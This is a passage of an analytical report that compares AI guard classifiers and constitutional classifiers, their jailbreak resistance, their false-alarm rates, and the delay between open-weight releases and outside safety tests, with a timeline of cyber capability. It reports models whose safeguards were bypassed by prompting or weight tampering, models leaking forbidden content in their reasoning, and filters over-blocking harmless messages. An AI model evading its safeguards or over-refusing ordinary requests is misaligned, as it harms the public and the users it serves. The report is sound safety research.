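| Late 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Open | Reasons step by step about the operator's policy |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ (Anthropic) | Closed | Judges each answer together with its request, at much lower cost |
| August 2026 | Shieldstral (Mistral) | Open | Checks images as well as text |

Some of these are the papers' dates, so the models may have come out slightly earlier. Meta has also updated Llama Guard several times, most recently with the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 in 2025.

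Newer open guards are easier to adapt. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories of harm, whereas an operator can give gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral a new policy without retraining it. But *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so its performance depends on how well the operator writes one.

### Detection of plainly harmful requests

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the broadest independent comparison, *BELLS-O*, which tested 33 filters from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells filters, and UK AISI gave the project a grant. Their test of requests has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The table shows some of the results, including those for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

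| Filter | Weights | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | CBRN requests caught | Cyber requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 99% |
| WildGuard | Open | 92.5% | 0.3% | 97% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 70.4% | 2.0% | 77% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open | 18.3% | 0.0% | 58% | 0% |
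| Lakera Guard | Closed | 89.6% | 20.3% | 98% | 92% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Closed | 74.1% | 2.3% | 88% | 90% |
| Microsoft Azure's text filter | Closed | 52.9% | 1.7% | 51% | 7% |

The best open guards beat all three commercial services. Part of the difference comes from the services' intended uses. Azure's filter caught at least 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm requests but only 7% of cyberattack requests, which probably reflects a narrow purpose more than poor engineering. Qwen3Guard's score also depends on a strict setting that counts borderline requests as harmful. On its looser setting, it caught 82.3%.

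These results give little evidence of how guards handle the hardest decisions in biology and cybersecurity. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, and their harmless prompts were everyday ones, not questions from virologists or security testers. A guard could catch every CBRN request in this test and still be unable to tell vaccine research from weapons work. The test also gives one result for all CBRN requests, with no separate figure for biology.

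The false-alarm rates are also too imprecise for a service with heavy traffic. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its true rate could be as high as 1.3%, or about 130 needless blocks per 10,000 requests. A tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

Other tests rank the same guards differently. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 84% of unsafe content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard missed up to 75% of it. That test includes profanity and health misinformation, which a policy written mainly to prevent crime might allow. A guard's accuracy can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young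 (2025) rephrased the instructions given to ShieldGemma 2B, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%.

Mistral reports an average F1 of 84.9% for Shieldstral on text, the same as for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times its size. The OpenAI model did better at applying unfamiliar policies, scoring 94.1% to Shieldstral's 91.3%. Mistral compared Shieldstral only with other open guards, and Waibl and colleagues did not test it.

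**Languages.** There is little evidence on how well guards work outside English. GuardBench, a benchmark by European Commission researchers, covers French, German, Italian and Spanish as well as English. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models scored 85 to 86% on it despite being trained only on English. That is encouraging for major European languages, but it does not show how well guards work in languages such as Zulu. Mistral tested Shieldstral in up to 28 languages, and *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists multilingual coverage among the things the company is still improving. Anthropic translated some of its training examples into other languages, but its papers do not compare detection rates by language.

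### Filters that outsiders cannot test separately

Anyone can buy access to the commercial services in the table, and some are free. CeSIA's *BELLS-O* documentation also lists services from Amazon and NeuralTrust. But Anthropic runs constitutional classifiers, the best-known proprietary filter, only around its own models, so Waibl and colleagues had to leave them out. Outsiders can attack a protected Claude model and see what gets through, but they cannot easily tell whether the filter or the model's own refusal training stopped an attack.

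OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service also hinder comparison because they restrict adversarial testing, which is why Young left out their filters. Anthropic has given permission to some testers, including UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, but most detailed figures on constitutional classifiers come from Anthropic.

### Resistance to attack

Open guards do well on fixed lists of jailbreaks, which are a fairly easy test. Young cites a result in which WildGuard, used as a live filter, cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. Sharma and colleagues report a similar effect for constitutional classifiers, which raised the share of jailbreak attempts that Claude refused from 14% to more than 95%. We can't tell from these results which filter is better, because the two tests used different attacks and, in both, developers tested their own filter.

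Open guards are much less accurate on unseen prompts. Young tested ten of them in November 2025 on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which presented the request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's from 87.1% to 41.5%. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on harmful prompts alone also fell, from about 90% to roughly a third, so the drop is not explained by the public collections containing many more harmless prompts.

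The guards may have trained on the public prompts, as Young suggests. But some of the new prompts may be ones a filter should allow. One of Young's examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a company's security staff could reasonably want to know. The fall is so large that guards probably generalize badly, but 33.8% may be too pessimistic.

Young also found that two guards sometimes answered harmful requests instead of labelling them. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses. An operator can avoid most of the danger by never showing the guard's output to users.

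Waibl and colleagues tested a different set of filters against jailbreaks, which did not include Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. Lakera Guard, a specialized jailbreak detector, caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. General-purpose models did better when asked whether a prompt was harmful. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of attacks and flagged 14.7% of the harmless requests, similar to 90.5% and 15.9% for the closed GPT-5.2. Few ordinary users write in the style of a jailbreak, so all these false-alarm rates would be much lower on normal traffic.

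In 2026, Cisco tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, and found that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 79 to 92% of the time. These rates therefore don't measure the model's quality as a filter.

The strongest evidence for constitutional classifiers comes from a test in which Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype they attacked refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues used automated attacks to test a different version that was practical enough for public use.

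A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported both kinds of result for a single system. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks. One may still exist. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

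There appears to be no comparable public test of an open guard. An open guard would have a disadvantage, because attackers could download it and practise bypassing it on their own computers without risking a ban. A host could make this harder by training a private version.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) suggests how much open-weight models might gain from filters. It used an AI agent that adapted its attacks to each model's weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8, tested with Anthropic's safeguards in place, scored 90 out of 100 for resistance, while the three open-weight models, with no added filter, scored between 35 and 58. Two of those models had scored within 1.4 points of Claude on standard benchmarks.

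Ubicloud attributes most of this gap to filters, but its study cannot confirm that because it did not test the open-weight models with a guard classifier. The scores also rest on only about 12 attempts for each model and type of attack. Models sometimes refused in their final answer but gave the forbidden content in their visible reasoning, so any host's filter has to check the reasoning too.

### The cost of filtering

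Filters use computing power, delay answers and block some legitimate requests. Anthropic's first practical constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs that followed. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

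| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one if needed | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a stronger filter if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

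The newest design adds less than 1% to computing, compared with about 23.7% for the design in the first row, if that figure applies to it. The newest design's low refusal rate matters just as much. In the earlier example, with 1 harmful request in 10,000, it would block at most five harmless requests for each harmful one, instead of 100.

The newest design may also be harder to break, but this is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have yielded 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none.

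Most of the saving in computation comes from the probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model calculates anyway while writing its answer. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter. The probe and the stronger filter are also less likely to make the same mistakes than two ordinary filters are, so combining their scores improves detection. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so the refusal rate can be much higher for scientists even when the average is low.

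Hosts of open-weight models could copy this design, because anyone who runs the weights can read those internal numbers. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. But each model needs its own probe, and Anthropic has left some details of its method out of its papers for security reasons.

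Ordinary open guards are already cheap to run. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard 8B on a rented data-centre chip, and it checked a request in 0.19 seconds. Processing requests in batches cut the cost from 13 cents per thousand requests to less than half a cent. At that rate, checking a million short requests and their answers would cost about $15. Using GPT-5.2 as the filter would cost about $950 for the answers alone. Shieldstral is even smaller and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

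Computing costs are therefore unlikely to be what stops most hosts from filtering. Blocking harmless messages is a more serious problem, even for companies with large safety teams. Ubicloud reports that Claude Fable 5's filters at first blocked the message "hello" and flagged the word "cancer".

### The lag under three standards

Two filters are comparable here if they cover the same kind of harm, are tested against the same kind of attack and stay under the same limit on false alarms. The first standard below uses Waibl and colleagues' test of plainly harmful requests, and the other two use Anthropic's tests with human attackers.

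| Standard | First closed system known to meet it | First open guard known to meet it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch at least 90% of plainly harmful requests and block at most 1% of harmless ones | Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter (2025) | WildGuard (2024) | None: open guards were first |
| Allow no universal CBRN jailbreak in 3,000 hours of attacks | Constitutional classifier prototype (January 2025) | None by December 2026 | At least 22 months |
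| Allow none in 1,700 hours while refusing at most 0.1% of real traffic | Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) | None by December 2026 | At least 10 months |

WildGuard's weights have not changed since 2024, so its 2026 test result also holds for its release date. Older closed models that Waibl and colleagues did not test might have met the first standard earlier. None of the commercial filter services in their comparison meets that standard even now.

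The other two lags are right-censored, mostly because there has been too little testing. Nobody has shown that Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard would fail a 1,700-hour attack, although Young's results suggest that Qwen3Guard would. If an open guard could already withstand one, the true lag would be shorter than the table implies. An outside group could test this by putting the best open guard around an open-weight model and running the same kind of bounty.

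### Who uses open guards

Open guards help an operator who wants to prevent misuse by its customers, but they do nothing against someone who runs a private copy to misuse it. Better guards can therefore reduce the safeguard lag only for hosted copies.

There seem to be no public figures on what share of companies running open-weight models also use a guard. Download counts would not provide this figure, because they do not show whether anyone runs the guard in a live service.

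Indirect evidence suggests that many hosts let their customers decide whether to filter. CeSIA's documentation lists Together AI as a provider of Llama Guard, yet Together AI served Kimi K3 without a filter in August 2026. A month earlier, Ubicloud ran its standard benchmarks on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own services and on Together AI. It reports only three blocked prompts, all at Moonshot, though the real number could be higher because some blocks may have looked like ordinary refusals.

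Sending the same harmful and harmless prompts to every major host of one open-weight model would give a better estimate. Hosts that refuse many more prompts than the model does without a filter are probably using one. Weighting the results by each host's traffic would then show how much of the model's hosted use is filtered.

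## When evaluations and safety documents appear

A company deciding whether to host a new open-weight model, and which filters to add, needs to know what the model can do and what it refuses. The evaluation lag is how long the company has to wait for public test results. For leading open-weight models, the wait for a government test fell from seven months or more in early 2025 to about a month or less in 2026. Nearly all the results still came after the developer had released the weights and could no longer withdraw them.

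### Release dates and test dates

The table gives the earliest outside results with a known date, but earlier ones may exist. Lags are measured from the announcement, with a second figure measured from the release of the weights where that came later. A dash means that no dated result is known, though results may exist.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Developer's own safety results | First outside test of dangerous capability | First outside test of safeguards |
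|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day | September 17, 2025 (240 days) | CAISI, September 2025 (7 to 8 months) | By July 30, 2025 (at most 191 days) |
| gpt-oss | August 5, 2025 | Same day | Same day | CAISI, September 2025 (4 to 8 weeks) | By November 5, 2025 (at most 92 days) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | Same day | – | CAISI, December 12, 2025 (36 days) | – |
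| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | Same day | – | CAISI, May 2026 (7 to 37 days) | FAR.AI, ten days after CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | Same day | None by July; cyber scores in August | Two security companies, by June 25 (9 days) | CAISI, July 17 (31 days) |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Due by July 27 | – | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23 (7 days; 4 days before the weights were due) | Same test, cyber only |
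| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 28 | Cyber scores by August 28 | CAISI, September 17 (34 days; 20 from weights) | Anthropic, September 29 (46 days; 32 from weights) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | November 4 | Cyber scores in October | – | Arena, December 3 (41 days; 29 from weights) |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 7, 2025 | Never | Same day | In OpenAI's own document, same day | In OpenAI's own document, same day |
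| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | June 9, 2026 | Never | Same day | – | UK AISI, in Anthropic's launch announcement |

Five of these are government tests published since December 2025. Their median lag from the release of the weights is between 20 and 31 days, depending on which day in May CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 Pro results. Five tests are too few to establish a trend within 2026.

The date for DeepSeek's own results is that of its peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites for R1's vulnerability to jailbreaks. Sources disagree about when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but 凤凰网科技 reported on August 29 that it had done so the night before, which supports August 28 over August 25.

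UK AISI and CAISI updated their Kimi K3 results on August 12, three weeks after first publishing them, so the table uses first publication dates throughout. *Beyond the Binary* went online as a preprint in February 2026, but it is dated July 30, 2025, and describes OpenAI's release of an open-weight model as still to come.

For GLM-5.2, the lag depends on who counts as a tester. Nine days after the model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported results from the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. The companies tested how well the model investigated security incidents and found software flaws, skills that help defenders as well as attackers. The first government results and the first dated results on safeguards appeared 31 days after release.

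Z.ai took even longer to publish its own cyber results for GLM-5.2. CAISI had found none when it assessed the model in July. KIberblick reproduces a table from the GLM-5.3 model card with scores for both models, including 77.2 for GLM-5.2 on CyberGym and 24.4 on ExploitBench. Z.ai therefore published those figures up to 73 days after GLM-5.2's release, as a baseline for GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face links to a research paper first posted in February 2026, six months before the model came out. The paper cannot contain tests of GLM-5.3 unless Z.ai has since revised it.

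### Closed models' reports at launch

OpenAI and Anthropic published safety results for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 on the day they released each model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five developers and found that the one for GPT-5 described the most extensive safety tests. The tests covered biology and cybersecurity and involved several outside organisations.

A report published at launch is prompt, but the developer writes it and may control what the public learns even when outsiders do the testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers gave Google DeepMind their data and analyses, and the company's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote internal reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

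A launch-day report also does not show that the results influenced the decision to release. A safety team that received the results the night before would have had little chance to object. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. If developers did this, researchers could measure review time, which is more useful than the interval between release and publication.

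Developers of closed models have also published test results late. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected developers' tests of their own models for problems such as unfairness. Of the 1,493 results, 87% came out with the model and 13% later. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, a closed model, appeared a year and a half after release. The 87% figure suggests that developers who publish nothing at release seldom publish results later. It does not mean that most models had results at launch, because the calculation leaves out tests that developers never published.

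### Time spent testing and time spent publishing

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but didn't publish the results until December 12, so at least 12 of the 36 days between release and publication were not spent on testing. Faster publication alone could have shortened both lags by more than a quarter.

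UK AISI waited much longer to publish its cyber tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It kept the results internal until its comparison of July 17, 2026, at least nine months after the newest of those models came out. The British government may have known about the models' capabilities long before the public did. A lag measured from public evaluations therefore overstates how long officials lacked information, though not how long hosts and most defenders lacked it.

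Faster evaluations usually involve less testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside testers with more time can adapt and debug their methods, and are more likely to find hidden capabilities. Short access is easier for developers because it does not delay the release.

The government tests fit this pattern. The Kimi K3 results took a week and covered only some cyber tests, while the GLM-5.2 results took a month and covered several sciences, software engineering and four kinds of safeguard. Both the shorter time and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited its tests. A sensible compromise would be to publish a short assessment before the weights come out and a full one afterwards.

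### What developers of open-weight models document

Casper and colleagues conducted the most systematic survey of open-weight developers' safety documents. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October 15 that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model, treating models with shared documentation as one family.

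The study recorded how much coverage the documentation gave each of five safeguards: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper. It counted only safeguards that matter specifically for open weights, so it excluded ordinary refusal training and separate guard classifiers.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it | Most detailed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 | A section (IBM's Granite 3.3) |
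| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 | A paper (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None | – |
| Releasing the model in stages | None | – |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | None | – |

All five American developers mentioned selecting training data. Of the other five, only Alibaba did, and it gave the subject no more than three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Among the documents for image and video generators, only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned selecting data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other four safeguards.

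Casper and colleagues recorded how much developers wrote, not whether the measures worked or when the documents appeared, and they stress that their table is not a scorecard. Because they chose models by downloads, the sample favors small models that run on ordinary hardware and is less informative about the most capable open-weight models than its size suggests.

Surveys of larger samples give less detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for safety-related words. This method cannot distinguish a test result from a general warning. All but two of the models had a model card, the standard descriptive page, but the cards varied widely in quality and the licences often did not address safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100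 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical subjects, while often fewer than half covered the most important safety subjects.

*Beyond the Binary* compares developers without a fixed sample or coding scheme. It notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework does not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral had published a method for moderating inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, adds that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, so the postponement did little to delay the availability of that capability.

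In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades for information sharing followed a similar pattern, from B+ for Anthropic to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral.

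According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users choose their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to grading an open-weight developer on account bans or output filters, but it does little to justify a low grade for risk assessment, because any developer can test a model and publish the results before releasing the weights.

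### What the law requires and when

The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of those models can comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. According to Tse and colleagues, the Code expects evaluations, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. It emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards.

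These rules could lead to earlier testing without giving the public earlier results. Under the Code, a developer sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office at about the time it puts the model on the market. It doesn't have to publish the full report, and must publish a summary only if that is needed to reduce the risk. A company that substantially changes someone else's model can become its legal provider, with duties of its own, so one set of weights can lead to several reports on different dates.

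According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary technical standards. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control and users' rights. None of these measures appears to require developers to publish misuse tests before releasing weights, and incident reports come only after an incident.

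In September 2026, a Chinese national standards committee recommended that developers and open-source communities tell users about a model's risks and specify prohibited uses. This information would accompany the download, so following the recommendation would mean publishing some safety information on release day, though not necessarily test results.

Z.ai has since endorsed stricter practices than these in the November 2026 framework that its staff wrote with Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. They also consider testing a model after harmful fine-tuning necessary before release, and want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training or the model's tools. The framework is not binding, but outsiders will be able to compare Z.ai's next open-weight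 release with it.

### What can be inferred from the lag

Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, so test results that come out later can influence only hosts, defenders and the next version of the model. The test of Kimi K3 is the only open-weight test in the table that appeared before the developer's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot could have used the results to reconsider the release, although it was not obliged to.

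New models also quickly make test results outdated. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, the day after Moonshot announced the stronger Kimi K3. If Moonshot published K3's weights on its July 27 deadline, GLM-5.2 had led open-weight models for at most 41 days, and the full government results were unavailable for the first 31.

The lags in the table are probably much shorter than those for open-weight models in general, because government testers choose models at or near the top in capability. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model, even though a month after release it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek-R1 had a month after its own release. Suppose developers release ten models. Testers publish results for the best three after 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other seven are still untested after six months. The average lag for the tested models is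 30 days, but the median for all ten is more than six months.

This bias matters more for safeguards than for the most advanced capabilities. Only the leading models have those capabilities, but someone who needs only moderate capability for misuse can choose a less protected model that no government has tested. CAISI also focuses on Chinese models, so the table is weaker evidence about how soon American or European open-weight models get an independent test.

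A short evaluation lag is not a sign of good safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3 after only seven days and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Conversely, an untested model may be well protected.

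## Both lags on one timeline: cyber capability in 2026

Cyber operations is the best field for calculating the two lags together, because testers have measured both the capability and the safeguards of several open-weight models there within a single year. No tester has published such a calculation, so the one below is original, but its dates come from published releases and tests.

It uses two capability levels. One is that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026. The other is that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders on April 7. It also uses three safeguard standards:

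- **Refusal:** the model refuses most openly malicious cyber requests sent one at a time, including with public jailbreaks.
- **Exploit development:** the model, working as an agent, does not help unvetted users build exploits, even when they state no malicious purpose.
- **Tampering:** the model's protection survives deliberate changes to its weights.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

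CAISI and UK AISI both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, although UK AISI did so only on its narrow tasks. The match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is less certain.

Exploit development is the best test of that match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but it was unclear whether the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. GLM-5.3's high score on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of a match, especially as Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score on that benchmark.

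GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly at building exploits. Vonk cites Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Chance could easily explain both differences. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold. But a model with a true success rate of 3% would also score zero about one time in twenty, so the older models may have had a little of the same ability.

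Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a rival's open-weight model as dangerous. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) has argued that fears about such models are exaggerated, but accepts that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures".

One measure suggests the opposite. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of runs. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, according to scores Epoch AI collected. The two tests may not use the same scenarios, but the comparison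 suggests that GLM-5.3 was weaker at completing an attack from start to finish.

The main calculation counts GLM-5.3 as a match because its exploit results are so close. The sensitivity test below gives the result without counting it as a match.

### The timeline

| Date | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, one of the American models that together answered 8% of jailbroken requests in CAISI's tests | |
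| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders | |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with filters against exploit development | |
| June 16 | | GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, refuses most openly malicious requests and helps build exploits |
| August 28 | | GLM-5.3's weights come out; it matches Mythos Preview on exploits and helps build them |

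The capability lag was 131 days (4.3 months) at the level of Opus 4.6 and 143 days (4.7 months) at the level of Mythos Preview. Sources disagree by three days about when each open-weight model came out, but this doesn't affect any conclusion here.

The lag was hardly longer for Mythos Preview, although that model was a much bigger step. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in closed models' cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the earlier trend, closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026, but GLM-5.3 reached it in August. This is only one case, but it suggests that a large jump by a closed developer does not necessarily give defenders a longer head start.

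### What the three standards give

**Refusal.** GLM-5.2 met this standard on the day its weights came out. Counting from GPT-5's release, the safeguard lag was 313 days, or 10.3 months. But GPT-5 is less capable than Opus 4.6. If only closed models at the level of Opus 4.6 count, the lag could be as short as 131 days, assuming Opus 4.6 met the standard at launch.

The exposure period at this level was zero under either count. Subtracting the capability lag from the longer safeguard lag would wrongly give 182 days, because GPT-5 met the standard 182 days before Opus 4.6 existed.

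GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. It refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but prompting alone got past its safeguards in 64% of Anthropic's simulated trials. Those trials differed from CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which used single requests. If the trial results count as a safeguard failure, a new exposure period began at the higher capability level on August 28.

**Exploit development.** No open-weight model at either level is known to meet this standard, so the lag is right-censored. Its start date is also uncertain. The latest plausible date is June 9, because Fable 5's filters stopped testers from making any progress on offensive tasks unless they tried to evade them. The Next Web reports that Opus 4.7 also refused SaferAI's cyber tasks, so a closed model may have met the standard earlier. The lag could have started on April 7, if restricting Mythos Preview to chosen defenders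 counts as a safeguard, or on February 5, if Opus 4.6 refused such work from launch.

The minimum also depends on the end date. The cautious choice is October 29, when AsiaOne reported Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3. Counting to December 5 assumes that no newer open-weight model meets the standard, which is plausible because the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

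The tampering standard does not apply to closed models, because outsiders cannot freely alter their weights. The safeguard lag is therefore undefined, since there is no closed-model date to count from. The exposure period is still defined, because it depends only on open-weight dates. Anthropic showed on September 29 that altering GLM-5.3 removed nearly all its refusals. CAISI did not alter GLM-5.2 but states that such changes can remove the refusals of open-weight models in general.

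| Standard | Safeguard lag | Exposure at the level of Opus 4.6 | Exposure at the level of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 131 to 313 days | None | None, or at least 32 to 99 days if Anthropic's prompting trials count |
| Exploit development | At least 142 to 303 days | At least 135 to 172 days | At least 62 to 99 days |
| Tampering | Undefined | At least 105 to 172 days | At least 32 to 99 days |

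In the exposure columns, the lower figure stops at the last relevant published test and the higher one at December 5.

### How much depends on the choices

Changing the closed baseline or the matching rule shifts the capability lag considerably, but it affects the exposure period for exploit development only when a different open-weight model becomes the match.

| Closed model | Open-weight match | Capability lag | Exposure for exploit development |
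|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 131 days | At least 135 to 172 days |
| Opus 4.6, including long attacks | Kimi K3 | 172 days | At least 94 to 131 days |
| Mythos Preview, from its limited release | GLM-5.3 | 143 days | At least 62 to 99 days |
| GPT-5.5, released April 23 | GLM-5.3 | 127 days | At least 62 to 99 days |
| Fable 5, as the first public model at this level | GLM-5.3 | 80 days | At least 62 to 99 days |
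| Mythos Preview | None by December 5 | At least 242 days | Not yet begun |

The table includes Kimi K3 because UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 partway through a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, so it is the next candidate for matching Opus 4.6, though UK AISI and CAISI did not say whether it does. The calculation assumes that Moonshot met its July 27 deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights.

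GPT-5.5 is a useful alternative to Mythos Preview because anyone could use it. Some arguments that the two were equally capable relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the version that defenders received in April was much better at building exploits.

GLM-5.3's 80-day lag behind Fable 5 does not apply to unvetted users, who could not get this capability from Anthropic without getting past Fable 5's filters.

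General capability indices would have given a rough forecast that was slightly early. Adding Epoch AI's four-month average to the date of Mythos Preview's limited release gives August 7, and adding the 93 days that Raschka measured in December gives July 9. GLM-5.3's weights came out three weeks after the August date and seven weeks after the July one.

Whether we count only the newest model or all released weights matters most for refusal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's narrow tasks, but Struppek and colleagues got past its safeguards almost every time. At that lower capability level, the exposure period for new models lasted 53 days, until GLM-5.2 came out. For all released weights, it was still running on December 5, after 225 days, because people can still run V4 Pro.

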